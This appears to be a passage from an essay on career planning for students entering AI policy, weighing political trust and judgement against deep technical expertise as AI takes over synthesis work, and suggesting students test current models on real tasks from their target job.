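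This view is hard for newcomers to act on. Trust takes years to earn, and a student may not have those years if Lifland and colleagues are right. Many people also believe they have good judgement, but Tetlock found that even professional experts forecast politics only slightly better than chance. Anyone relying on judgement as their main skill should have some record of getting things right, such as scored forecasts.

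Others conclude the opposite, that AI makes general synthesis easy and so favours deep expertise. Within minutes, a model can combine economics, history and computer science in a readable brief, which used to be the strategic generalist's speciality. An official with five fluent briefs on chip controls needs someone who can see which one is wrong. For example, a brief that used the wrong convention to count a chip's operations could halve the chip's processing score, and most generalists wouldn't notice because it would read just as well.

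Developers can often train AI to do work that experts can check, because they can use the checks as feedback. Deep technical expertise may therefore lose its value sooner than political trust, though it remains valuable while models still make mistakes that only an expert can find. Experts who also know how a regulator uses a technical figure, and what happens if it is wrong, should keep their advantage longer.

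Under either view, the worst position belongs to someone who summarises other people's technical work, can't check it, and has no special standing with officials, because they compete directly with a cheap AI product. Until recently, this was a common and sensible first job in policy.

A student can get a rough idea of what is still worth learning by giving a current model a real task from the job they want, then asking an experienced person what they would correct. But one reassuring result isn't enough to justify a five-year plan. Todd gave the example of AI that can do 0.5% of a job and improves eightfold each year. A year later it can do 4%, which is easy to ignore, and the year after that 32%. By the fourth year it can do almost everything, and a student who started a doctorate after running the test in the first year would not yet have graduated.
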